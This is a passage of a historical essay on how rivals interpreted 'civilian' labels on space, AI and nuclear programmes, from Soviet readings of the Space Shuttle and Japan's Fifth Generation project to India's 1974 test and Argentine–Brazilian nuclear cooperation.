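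The status of spy satellites remained unsettled after scientific satellites were accepted. A United Nations committee agreed in 1959 that spacecraft could pass over any territory, but only for peaceful uses of space. Hall shows how American officials tried to present military satellites as peaceful. In October 1958 the head of the Pentagon's research agency ordered the Air Force to stop calling its reconnaissance satellite a "Weapon System". He wanted it seen as a defence against surprise attack, which might weaken diplomatic protests. Eisenhower's officials also restricted work on actual space weapons. In the week after he thanked the Russians, Quarles told Air Force generals to stop considering satellites as carriers for nuclear bombs, and the administration later allowed only studies of offensive weapons in space.

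The Soviet Union objected to spy satellites at the United Nations in the early 1960s. It dropped the objection in 1963, by which time it was flying its own. A shared interest in reconnaissance explains that change more easily than the new American name does.

### A race that neither label prevented

The scientific framing did not prevent a race to launch the first satellite, and may have helped to start one by giving Korolev a rival and a deadline. This was at first a technology race. The framing cannot have caused the missile build-up, because the Soviet government had ordered the R-7 as a weapon more than a year before Hagerty's announcement.

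The Soviet Union's civilian label did not reassure the United States either. The official announcement of Sputnik presented it as part of the research programme for the International Geophysical Year. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon", a missile that could carry nuclear explosives across oceans. He was right about the rocket, because the R-7 that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead. This made it hard to tell a civilian programme from a military one.

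Americans were quicker to believe in Soviet rockets after a satellite launch than after a military announcement. On 27 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. Siddiqi writes that most of the American press and public ignored or dismissed the announcement. Thirty-eight days later Sputnik began sending radio signals that amateurs could pick up, and the doubts about Soviet rockets largely disappeared.

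In July 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA as a civilian space agency and left military space work with the Defense Department. The Soviet Union had no such division. In a decree on Object D, a planned satellite, the USSR Council of Ministers (1956) cited the project's "great scientific and defense importance". The ministers made the Academy of Sciences responsible for the research, the Ministry of the Defense Industry for building the satellite and the Ministry of Defense for launching it. They listed photographing the Earth's surface as a research topic under astronomy.

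### What Soviet analysts inferred from the Shuttle

NASA had been a civilian agency for more than 13 years when President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in early 1972. The Shuttle would take off like a rocket, land like an aeroplane and fly again. NASA expected it to make space launches much cheaper and planned up to 60 flights a year, some of them for the Pentagon.

Several Soviet institutes tried to work out what the Shuttle was really for. In the best-known study, the mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze of the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow concluded in 1976 that the Shuttle was probably an orbital bomber or reconnaissance craft. Rumours about the study circulated for decades before a Russian researcher published the text in 2019. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* explains the study's reasoning.

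Two Soviet mathematicians first examined the Shuttle's cost. Its orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, made up about two thirds of the mass that each launch put into orbit, so an ordinary rocket of similar size could carry about three times as much cargo. The mathematicians could not see how reusing the orbiter would make up for this. TsNIIMash, the Soviet Union's leading space research institute, also found that the Shuttle would not deliver the promised savings. Its director, Yuri Mozzhorin, recalled that American rockets had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and that NASA was now talking of launching 1,770 tons a year and bringing 820 tons back. He took this as proof of a military goal.

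Soviet analysts were right that the Shuttle would not save money, but they wrongly concluded that the promised savings were a cover story. NASA and its supporters had persuaded themselves that the savings were real. *Target Moscow (part 2)*, in The Space Review, describes the Americans as "lying to themselves".

The second clue was cross-range, the distance that a returning spacecraft can glide to either side of its orbital path. The Shuttle's was to be about 2,040 km, against 200 to 500 km for a capsule. During a 90-minute polar orbit, the Earth's rotation carries Vandenberg Air Force Base in California about 2,050 km east, so a spacecraft returning there after one orbit has to glide roughly that far sideways. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze acknowledged that such a landing would also be useful in an emergency. But they inferred that the cross-range was mainly for single-orbit military flights,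 because the Air Force had asked for it and NASA had not.

The Shuttle's payload seemed to confirm that it was military, although two Soviet institutes disagreed about what kind of weapon it was. The Shuttle had to be able to land with 14.5 tons on board, which was also the most it could carry from Vandenberg into a near-polar orbit 200 km up. At one institute, Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze concluded that the designers had started from this military load, and that the 29.5 tons it could lift from Florida were a by-product. Researchers at the other, Mozzhorin's institute, thought the Americans needed the return capacity to bring large laser and particle-beam weapons home for adjustment after testing them in orbit.

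The last clue to the Shuttle's purpose was the Air Force's plan to build a second launch site at Vandenberg. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze calculated that flights from there could cross Soviet or East European territory on their first orbit. The Shuttle would arrive from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north.

A translation error made the evidence of the Shuttle's military purpose look stronger. A 1974 American government report described the Defense Department as an important future user of the Shuttle, but the translation that Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze used described it as the "main" one. They added that NASA and the Pentagon ran two joint bodies to oversee the programme, and concluded from all this that the Shuttle was chiefly military.

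The study's most alarming scenario was an attack on Moscow. The Shuttle would take off from Vandenberg, approach from the south and dive into the upper atmosphere. At an altitude of 67 km the crew would release a nuclear bomb, which would land three to four minutes later, while the Shuttle climbed back out and glided back to California. The study ignored the obvious problem that the Shuttle had no bomb bay underneath and that its cargo bay doors, which were on top, could not open during re-entry.

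### The Buran decree came first

According to many accounts, this study led the Soviet Union to build Buran, its own shuttle. Boris Gubanov, a later chief designer of the programme, wrote in his memoirs that Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the institute, reported the findings to the party leadership, and that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, then ordered countermeasures. Sikharulidze's own memoirs also support this account.

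The study could not have prompted the decision to build Buran, because the party and government had already approved the programme in a decree of 17 February 1976. The institute printed the first version of the study nine days later, and Keldysh signed it on 24 March. The decree remained secret until 2004, which helped the mistaken story spread. Emil Popov, an official who had attended many of the high-level meetings on Buran, said in 2005 that the study had played no part in the decision. The Space Review quotes Siddiqi's view that the study's real use was to strengthen the leadership's commitment to a choice it had already made.

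Even with the story corrected, the military motive remains. The first aim Soviet leaders listed in the decree was to counter the "likely adversary's" efforts to expand the military use of space. They also mentioned science, the economy and experiments to develop space weapons. They told the Ministry of Defense to write the technical requirements and specified that Buran should carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to what the American shuttle could do.

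In June 1974 TsNIIMash and five other institutes found that a shuttle made little economic sense for the Soviet Union. The government went ahead anyway to keep strategic parity with the United States. The resulting programme, Buran, consumed a large part of the space budget for about a decade, made one uncrewed flight in November 1988 and ended in 1992.

People within the programme disagreed about the bombing theory. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, whose design bureau built Buran's airframe, called the study "nonsense" when it was presented to him. He had spent years designing a small military spaceplane and may have understood the Shuttle's abilities better than anyone else in the Soviet space industry, but he went on building Buran. A Soviet official could reject the idea that the Shuttle would dive on Moscow and still want a shuttle because the Americans were getting one.

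### How a civilian programme came to look military

The civilian label did not prevent competition in either case, but for different reasons. In 1955 Soviet officials repeated the label without objection and competed anyway, so a more convincing one would have changed little. In the 1970s the analysts rejected the label, and a more convincing one might at least have weakened the military argument for Buran.

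Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) helps to explain the second failure. Jervis argued that officials tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe about a rival. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze assumed from the start that the United States was hostile, and when a fact had several possible explanations, they chose the worst. They knew that the Shuttle would repair satellites and carry scientific laboratories, but they dismissed the civilian flights from Florida as "good cover".

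Once analysts reason in this way, further civilian activity cannot reassure them. If they expect a military programme to carry European laboratories to look civilian, they learn nothing from seeing one on board. The Buran decree came only seven months after an American crew docked with a Soviet one in orbit in July 1975.

Jervis also observed that people interpret evidence in light of what is already on their minds. Sikharulidze had worked on ways for Soviet lunar capsules to dip into the atmosphere, skip out and re-enter, and he imagined much the same manoeuvre for the Shuttle. The Soviet Union had also tested a missile in the late 1960s that could send a warhead into orbit and attack the United States from the south. The Space Review suggests that this led the two men to expect an American equivalent.

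Soviet analysts had another reason to assume that the American space programme was organised like their own. The Soviet programme had no civilian agency, so they had no experience of one that made its own decisions, and the name "NASA" may have done little to convince them that a programme was civilian. Korolev's circle had made a similar assumption twenty years earlier, when it expected the Americans to hide their satellite. Presenting a programme as civilian because a civilian agency runs it may therefore work best on a rival that also separates civilian and military agencies.

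Jervis noted that observers also tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and deliberate than it is. This fits the American misreading of the 1955 space commission and the Soviet reading of the Shuttle's budget. Soviet analysts looked for a plan behind figures that came from optimism and domestic politics. NASA had, for example, defended the programme partly as a source of jobs in California.

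In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence observers notice, using British judgements of Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. Political leaders gave most weight to their own theories and to vivid impressions, often from personal meetings, while intelligence services concentrated on the rival's military capabilities. Soviet institutes behaved much like the intelligence services. They trusted the payloads, orbits and gliding distances they could calculate more than NASA's description of its aims. The folder of American press articles that Korolev sent to Khrushchev was closer to the vivid evidence that influences leaders.

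The Soviet analysts considered written sources as well as hardware. They relied on the mistranslated American report and on published articles about NASA's planned missions because these supported a military reading. They believed statements about military use but doubted statements about civilian use, as signalling theory predicts. One mistranslated word could therefore outweigh many accurate announcements about civilian use.

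This explanation depends heavily on one study and on memoirs that participants wrote decades later. Nobody outside the Russian archives knows what the Soviet intelligence services told the leadership about the Shuttle, or whether they understood the difference between NASA and the Pentagon.

### The case for Soviet suspicion

The Soviet analysts had good reasons for part of their suspicion. The Pentagon was an important customer, and the Air Force had asked for the long cross-range. NASA's requirements also included a mission to launch a large payload into polar orbit from Vandenberg, and another to collect it and return to base. The payload in the second mission weighed 11,340 kg, the same as a secret American spy satellite called HEXAGON, as Day points out in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle*. Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze were therefore close to the truth when they traced the Shuttle's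 payload to a military need, but they mistook a secondary purpose for the main one and wrongly concluded that the Shuttle was meant to drop bombs rather than carry satellites.

The history of the first satellite is also a reason to read American labels cautiously. In 1955 the White House described its satellite as scientific while planning to use it as a precedent for spying. Soviet officials could not have read NSC 5520 at the time, but a rival who assumed that an American civilian space programme had an unstated military purpose would have been right on both occasions.

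The available evidence still suggested a mainly civilian programme. NASA had signed an agreement with European governments in 1973 for a laboratory in the Shuttle's cargo bay, and European companies were building it the following year. American trade magazines described the planned flights in detail. The mission profiles that worried the Soviet analysts were designed to avoid Soviet territory.

American defence officials knew the Shuttle could alarm the Soviet Union. In February 1978 William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, objected to a proposal by congressional auditors to drop the Vandenberg site and launch everything from Florida. He wrote that military satellites bound for polar orbit would then have to fly north over the Soviet Union, and that the launches would resemble a missile attack on Soviet radar. If a Shuttle broke up on the way, a severe Soviet response "cannot be discounted".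 Perry was defending Vandenberg partly as the safer site, although Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze had treated it as their best evidence of a planned attack.

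## Japan's civilian AI project of the 1980s and the foreign response

A few years after Soviet analysts suspected that the Shuttle was a hidden weapon, Japan began a civilian AI project that alarmed the United States and Western Europe. Foreigners believed that its purpose was civilian but feared that it would succeed. Japan was also an American ally, so the project is a useful test of how other countries respond to a civilian label when they have little suspicion of a military purpose.

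### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in October 1981, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, and launched it in 1982. The organisers counted four earlier generations of computers, which processed data, and the fifth was meant to reason with knowledge. Programmers would write facts and rules in a logical language, and machines with many processors working in parallel would draw conclusions from them.

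Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, one of the main promoters of Japan's Fifth Generation project, expected it to raise productivity in small firms, save energy, support medicine and education in an ageing society, and translate between languages. Garvey (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, calls it the first large national AI project free of both military influence and corporate profit motives. Its organisers planned no commercial products.

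The project began with about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, whom the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed from Japanese computer companies for three years at a time. Clifford, in *Dreaming Up the Future Computer*, put the cost at $450 million, most of it from the companies.

Fuchi's institute held open conferences and published a journal, both in English, and welcomed foreign scientists. John McCarthy, the American AI researcher who created the programming language Lisp, noted this in an early draft of his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He also wrote that many people, including Japanese, thought Japan had relied too heavily on imported science, and that the project was an attempt to stop copying. But original Japanese research made some Americans afraid of being overtaken. This fits Yoder's point that goodwill on one issue may not reassure a rival about another.

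### From 40 engineers to a national threat

The main warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) described their book, *The Fifth Generation*, as "a call to arms". They argued in Creative Computing (1984) that the Japanese would sell knowledge as other nations sell energy or food. They wanted the United States to make a similarly organised effort.

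The warning was plausible because Japanese companies had recently beaten American ones in other industries. Fifteen American manufacturers had made one generation of memory chips, but only three made the next in large numbers. Clifford reports that those three lost $46.5 million on the new chips in 1982, a loss their trade association blamed on Japanese competition.

MITI's record in software was much worse. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) found that most of the ministry's joint software projects had failed. The first, which ran from 1966 to 1972, recruited 200 engineers to produce a common programming language but never produced one. Another, from 1976 to 1981, was supposed to automate software production but finished only about 20 tools, many for a style of computing that was going out of use. These projects were a better precedent for the Fifth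 Generation than Japan's success in cars and memory chips, which some Americans expected it to repeat.

McCarthy expected the parallel machines to work but doubted that the project would reach its larger goals in ten years, because some of them, such as common-sense reasoning, required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the institute, he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning and was told that no one was. He thought Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their own governments, in language that suggested a "battle to the death" between two computer industries.

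Robert Cooper, who directed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, came to a similar view after visiting Japan. They thought the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Feigenbaum also had extensive contact with the project, but he came home alarmed. Visitors therefore disagreed despite the project's transparency about its activities, and Congress took much of its alarm from Feigenbaum's book.

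### Industry and Europe respond

In early 1982, William Norris, the chairman of the computer company Control Data, gathered industry leaders in Florida to discuss joint research. The meeting led to a consortium called the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Clifford reported that it had 13 members and a planned budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. Norris said that the need to cooperate "stems principally from the Japanese threat".

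Competition from Japan was probably not the only reason for forming MCC. Clifford suggests that it may have been as much a defence against IBM and AT&T, neither of which joined, as against Japan. IBM alone sold nearly as much electronic equipment as all 13 members combined. Norris had also proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities, but the proposal failed.

Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Community set up ESPRIT, both to support computing research. *Project START* describes these programmes and MCC as responses to "Japan's challenge". Garvey likewise argues that policymakers across the developed world believed the American warnings and funded AI projects of their own. The evidence here that Japan's project prompted the European programmes is their timing and how people described them. The evidence is better for the American military programme,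 because historians have compared its successive drafts.

### Strategic Computing

On 28 October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing* (1983), its plan for a new programme. DARPA chose three military applications, which were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group. It estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years, starting with $50 million in the 1984 budget year and rising to $150 million in 1986.

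The military applications accounted for only $48 million, or about 16 per cent, of the $295 million planned for the first three years. Most of the rest was for general technology, such as chips, parallel computers and speech recognition, and for shared research facilities. The Japanese and American programmes therefore differed more in stated purpose than in much of their research.

Some Americans took both labels at face value. In *New Generation computing*, a message to an online discussion group, Newman (1983) compared Moto-oka's social aims with Cooper and Kahn's description of a computer that would prepare a pilot's weapons. Newman concluded that the Japanese wanted to solve human problems while the Americans wanted better ways to kill people. He also expected the Japanese approach to yield profitable products while the United States wasted its talent on weapons. Someone could therefore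 believe that Japan's project was civilian, admire its aims and still see Japan as a competitor.

Partly because of its name, many observers assumed that the American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, was a hidden part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Cooper said that he had named both. DARPA first presented the computing programme to Congress three weeks after Reagan announced the missile defence plan in March 1983. The observers had some grounds for their assumption, since DARPA's plan gave missile defence as an extreme example of the need for automation. Cooper himself, however, did not believe that Reagan's missile defence would work.

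### How far the programme answered Japan

According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn already wanted a large increase in funding for computer research when he happened to take the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its plans. Cooper came to think that the Japanese project was no major threat, but it gave him what Roland and Shiman call a "potent political lever" for getting money. Their account is more complicated than the usual one, repeated in Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer*, in which Japan began its project and the United States followed suit.

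The argument for the programme changed as Kahn and his colleagues redrafted it:

| Draft | Foreign threat | Military applications | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan, which Kahn thought could take the lead in AI | Mostly left to a later programme | $648 million to $730 million over six years |
| May 1983 | The Soviet Union, although Kahn still called the programme "a fifth generation activity" | A pilot's assistant, battle management and an underwater vehicle, mainly in a second phase | $689 million for the first phase |
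| October 1983 | Larger enemy forces, with no country named in the summary | The main force driving the research | About $600 million over five years |

Cooper pushed for the military applications because he thought Congress and the armed forces would not pay for general computer research. Kahn added work on chips that could survive a nuclear explosion, but all three drafts had the same core of better chips, parallel computers and AI. A programme designed mainly to respond to one country would probably have changed more when the threat changed from Japan to the Soviet Union.

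Japan mattered more in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million requested. Feigenbaum told another House committee that DARPA, which he compared to MITI, was one of the agencies that could respond. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the funding into law in December.

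Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. The visit left him unworried about the project, but he used it to help raise the alarm. Hindsight may have affected his account, since once the project had failed he had a reason to play down any fear he had felt. His superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, seems to have been genuinely worried.

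Roland and Shiman count Japan's project as one of four causes of DARPA's programme, along with Kahn's technical ideas, Reagan's increase in defence spending, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess whether the programme would have happened without any one of these causes. The drafts and testimony suggest that Japan's project helped DARPA get funding, but that the idea was Kahn's and the military purpose was largely a way to gain support at home.

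### Why a commercial fear led to a military programme

The United States had no equivalent of MITI. The Defense Department supplied nearly 80 per cent of direct federal funding for information technology research, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 report to Congress, *Information Technology R&D*. The department was therefore the obvious channel for legislators who wanted to fund a response to Japanese computing.

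Research for the armed forces was also easier to defend than research to help American companies beat Japanese ones. Many American politicians and business leaders opposed industrial policy, in which the government picks companies or industries to support. In April 1990 DARPA's director, Craig Fields, lost his job after he used the agency's money to support an American firm and its competitors complained.

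The commercial and military fears were connected. In 1979, two years before MITI announced the Fifth Generation, the Defense Department started a programme to improve chips for weapons, partly because it feared that Japanese competition might destroy American chipmaking and leave the armed forces dependent on Japan for parts.

Japan was peaceful but still competed, because the competition was over civilian technology. The earlier worked example does not cover this case, since it assumed that a peaceful state would hold back. A more convincing civilian label would not have reassured anyone who feared losing the computer industry. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the competition that followed as an arms race lasting more than a decade. "Technology race" is more accurate, since Japan's project had no military side and MCC was a response by private companies.

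### Ally and military rival

Because Japan was an ally, American officials did not have to consider whether it would use the new computers to attack them. They would have had to consider this for a Soviet project with the same staff and stated aims, and might have dismissed its civilian label altogether. The Japanese case therefore shows that fear of economic loss alone can start a race, but not whether a civilian label reduces the fear of attack.

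The Japanese case does not show how the United States would have reacted if Japan had given the project to its armed forces. Washington might have welcomed a stronger ally or been more alarmed than it was.

The American response to Japan's project included military research, but this research was not directed at Japan. In 1983, DARPA wanted machines that would help outnumbered American forces, mainly against the Soviet Union. Japan's civilian project therefore helped win funding for military research directed at a third country. A government that calls its project civilian to reassure its main rival could overlook this effect.

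### How the two programmes ended

By June 1992 the Fifth Generation project was closing without meeting many of its goals. The New York Times put the spending at $400 million in a report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The computer industry had moved in a different direction, and the Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, but Feigenbaum told the Times that "no one is using the technology". According to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, the newspaper also reported that American computer scientists had overstated the threat to win government funding.

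Strategic Computing did not produce the intelligent machines it had promised either. It helped make massively parallel computers practical, but its managers gradually gave up on machine intelligence and turned to fast computing for scientific problems. The programme ended on 30 June 1993, after spending about $1 billion.

The fear that Japan would take over computing through AI therefore proved wrong, although American chipmakers had real losses to worry about. The early doubts of McCarthy, Cooper and Kahn show that people could see this at the time.

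## Peaceful nuclear and biological programmes

Few foreigners suspected Japan's computer project of hiding a weapon. Nuclear and biological programmes attract that suspicion much more readily, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for use in an attack. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, India, Argentina, Brazil, the United States and the Soviet Union described nuclear or biological programmes as peaceful, some more honestly than others.

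### India's "peaceful nuclear explosion"

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Thar Desert. Its foreign secretary telephoned David Schneider, deputy head of the American embassy in Delhi, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Schneider reported that the secretary had assured him India would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and could not afford military ones. Four days later Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wrote to her Pakistani counterpart, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. She denied that India wanted to dominate its neighbours (Dawn, *Indira's letter*, 2024) and offered to help with Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme (Joshi, *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning*, 2022).

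The term predated India's use of it, and both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But a device built to dig a canal could also be used to destroy a city, and the State Department told India in October 1970 that it could not distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The warning appears in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents.

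Calling the test peaceful also gave India a legal argument. India had made the plutonium in CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, reminded his ambassador that India had promised in 1956 to use the heavy water for peaceful purposes. According to the National Security Archive, India had long insisted that "any peaceful purposes" included explosives, so it could claim to have kept its promise.

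The label described India's plans more accurately than its abilities. Joshi quotes a note from early 1975 in which India's military chiefs said the explosion had "no part in our defense preparedness". Joshi thinks Gandhi wanted to assert India's independence from the superpowers and strengthen her position at home. India did not make a basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s, but the explosion had already shown that it could build a bomb.

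American intelligence had several clues before India's 1974 nuclear test. Around 1970 India stopped releasing figures on plutonium production, which led the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, to warn Indira Gandhi's government against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Secret sources reported in early 1972 that a test was near. In 1973 an American scientist posted to India grew suspicious when the director of its main nuclear research centre would not let him in. Even so, a formal estimate in August 1972 put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even", and analysts wrote less about the subject over the next 20 months.

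After the test, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In August 1974 it thought India would probably build a few weapons in secret, which India did not do for years. The peaceful label had little effect on this estimate. Five days after the explosion, the French ambassador, Jurgensen (1974), reported that hardly anyone took the label seriously, even in India.

### How Pakistan reacted

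In his published reply to Gandhi in June 1974, Bhutto wrote that her assurances might not outlast her, because "Governments change, as do national attitudes", while a military capability was permanent (original news report reprinted in Dawn, 2024). Jervis likewise argued that even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. The U.S. State Department's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) predicted that Bhutto would also place little credence in an Indian treaty obligation not to develop nuclear weapons, though he would welcome one.

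Pakistan's alarm was genuine, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5623 From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* (1974). The American ambassador, Henry Byroade, described "profound shock" and an urgent search for arms and for promises of protection from the major powers. Pakistan also postponed talks with India on travel and communications. Byroade thought nobody would be more pleased than the Pakistanis if India accepted international inspection to support its claim of peaceful intent. India did not, so it is unknown whether inspections would have reassured Pakistan.

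Pakistan began work on a bomb at least two years before India's test, so the test did not start the programme. In December 1971 it lost a war with India, and its eastern half became Bangladesh. According to Dawn, Bhutto gathered the country's leading scientists at a secret meeting in Multan in January 1972 and set them to work on a bomb. Joshi dates the order to that spring. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who wrote a history of the programme, also regards the 1971 defeat as the trigger, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Eating Grass* (2012).

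Pakistan's decision may even have contributed to India's. The National Security Archive notes that intelligence about Bhutto's plans had reached Gandhi, and cites political scientist Jacques Hymans's suggestion that it may have encouraged her to test. But Joshi, working from Indian archives, finds that India's Joint Intelligence Committee knew nothing of Pakistan's nuclear plans in November 1973. Both accounts could be right if the intelligence reached Gandhi but not the committee, though it would then be hard to say how much it influenced her.

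The test probably sped up Pakistan's programme and gave it a new route to the bomb. Soon afterwards A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto offering his services, and the two met that December, according to ThePrint. Khan knew how to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Until then Pakistan had concentrated on plutonium, and American officials estimated that with foreign help it could have enough plutonium for a device by 1977.

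Pakistan also described its nuclear programme as civilian. In June 1974 Byroade reported that Bhutto had rejected opposition demands for a nuclear weapons programme, although Bhutto had secretly ordered such a programme more than two years earlier. When Bhutto later told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that Pakistan did not want to explode a bomb, Kissinger replied that he was concerned with "realities" and not "words" (Dawn's *Bhutto faced US pressure on nuclear issue*). Kissinger also thought international safeguards on Pakistan's facilities were not enough, because Pakistan could break the agreement.

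Indian intelligence underestimated the Pakistani programme. India had found uranium enrichment very difficult, so its analysts looked mainly for plutonium. They also expected foreign safeguards to stop Pakistan from getting what it needed. They learned of the centrifuges only in 1979. Joshi argues that earlier discovery would have given India a realistic option of attacking first, because it was then much stronger militarily. If so, Pakistan's secrecy helped it avoid the kind of preventive war that Debs and Monteiro modelled.

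### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Foreign governments that did not believe India's claim that its test was peaceful reacted very differently. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once. It then asked India to accept stricter safeguards and ended the cooperation when India declined, as a Canadian minister recalled in a 1998 debate recorded by openparliament.ca. The Soviet Union, which had tried to discourage a test, did not criticise India and replaced some of the Canadian supplies. Kissinger (1974) cabled Washington the day after the explosion that organising a worldwide protest would be "highly unwise", because it would antagonise India and barely affect other countries' programmes.

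Kissinger did more about exports. In June he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", and in August he decided to bring together the main exporters of nuclear technology. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows how the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of this decision. The group's founders were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

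The test accelerated existing efforts to coordinate controls on nuclear exports, just as it accelerated Pakistan's existing bomb programme. On 25 March 1974, eight weeks before the explosion, an American government committee had proposed talks with other exporters about two sensitive technologies, enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel). An existing group of exporters kept a list of goods that required safeguards, but the list left out technology, and France did not belong to the group. The Americans feared that France would undercut the other exporters by selling without safeguards.

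French officials worried that other countries would see a new group of nuclear suppliers as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. In autumn 1975 the members voluntarily agreed to show restraint in selling sensitive technology, to consult each other about risky cases, and to require international safeguards on listed items. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next, and resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone.

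According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, India's 1974 nuclear explosion showed that buyers could misuse technology they had received for peaceful purposes. The new export restrictions therefore affected other countries that had also called their programmes peaceful, including Argentina and Brazil.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil looked like obvious candidates for a nuclear arms race. Both had military governments, both had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each army had plans for a war with the other. Both countries described their nuclear programmes as peaceful while secretly developing technology that could also produce material for bombs. In 2012 Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler brought former officials from both countries together for three days and questioned them about documents from the period. Their 2015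 study, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that even the CIA thought a dangerous spiral was possible.

Argentina built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. Brazil's army, navy and air force each had nuclear laboratories, in what Brazilians called the "parallel programme". The air force had deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that were suitable for underground nuclear tests. News of the shafts came out in 1986, but the government denied their purpose until 1990.

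Neither Brazil nor Argentina told the other everything, but their scientists had trained together in Europe and the United States and kept in touch. Spektor (2015) found in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that this informal contact reduced suspicion. Even Brazilian officials who thought Argentina might one day build a bomb felt no urgency about it. The Argentines knew about Cachimbo, although Brazil had never officially informed them, and decided not to let it disrupt cooperation. They also knew that Brazil's three armed services were competing for small budgets, so the secret laboratories looked less like a national plan to build a bomb.

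Did openness end the rivalry, or did better relations make openness possible? The order of events helps to answer this:

| Date | Political relations | Nuclear relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Both countries are under military rule and in dispute over dams on the Paraná River. | In January they issue a joint statement on nuclear cooperation. In August a US congressman, Paul Findley, proposes that they inspect each other. |
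| 1979–80 | They settle the river dispute. A Brazilian president visits Argentina for the first time in more than four decades. | They sign their first nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. |
| 1983 | Argentina returns to civilian rule. | Argentina tells Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it. |
| 1985 | Brazil returns to civilian rule. | Argentina seeks a system of mutual controls. |
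| 1987–88 | Two civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, build closer ties. | Brazil tells Argentina in advance of its own success in enrichment. Each president visits the other's once-secret plants. |
| 1991 | New presidents on both sides want to open their economies. | They create ABACC, a joint inspection agency. |

The military governments of Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate before either country had returned to democracy or opened its nuclear plants, so democratisation cannot have started the improvement in relations. The river settlement removed their most serious quarrel. Argentina had come close to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982, so it had reasons to want a quiet border with Brazil. Democratisation helped later, because Alfonsín and Sarney both wanted to bring their armed forces under control, and a public visit to a secret plant showed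 the generals that the civilian presidents were in charge of it.

Outside pressure gave Argentina and Brazil a common cause. Both resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil. Both governments hoped that by reassuring each other they could persuade the rest of the world to leave their programmes alone. Their openness was therefore aimed partly at Washington, where officials came to think that mutual inspections might be a sufficient guarantee.

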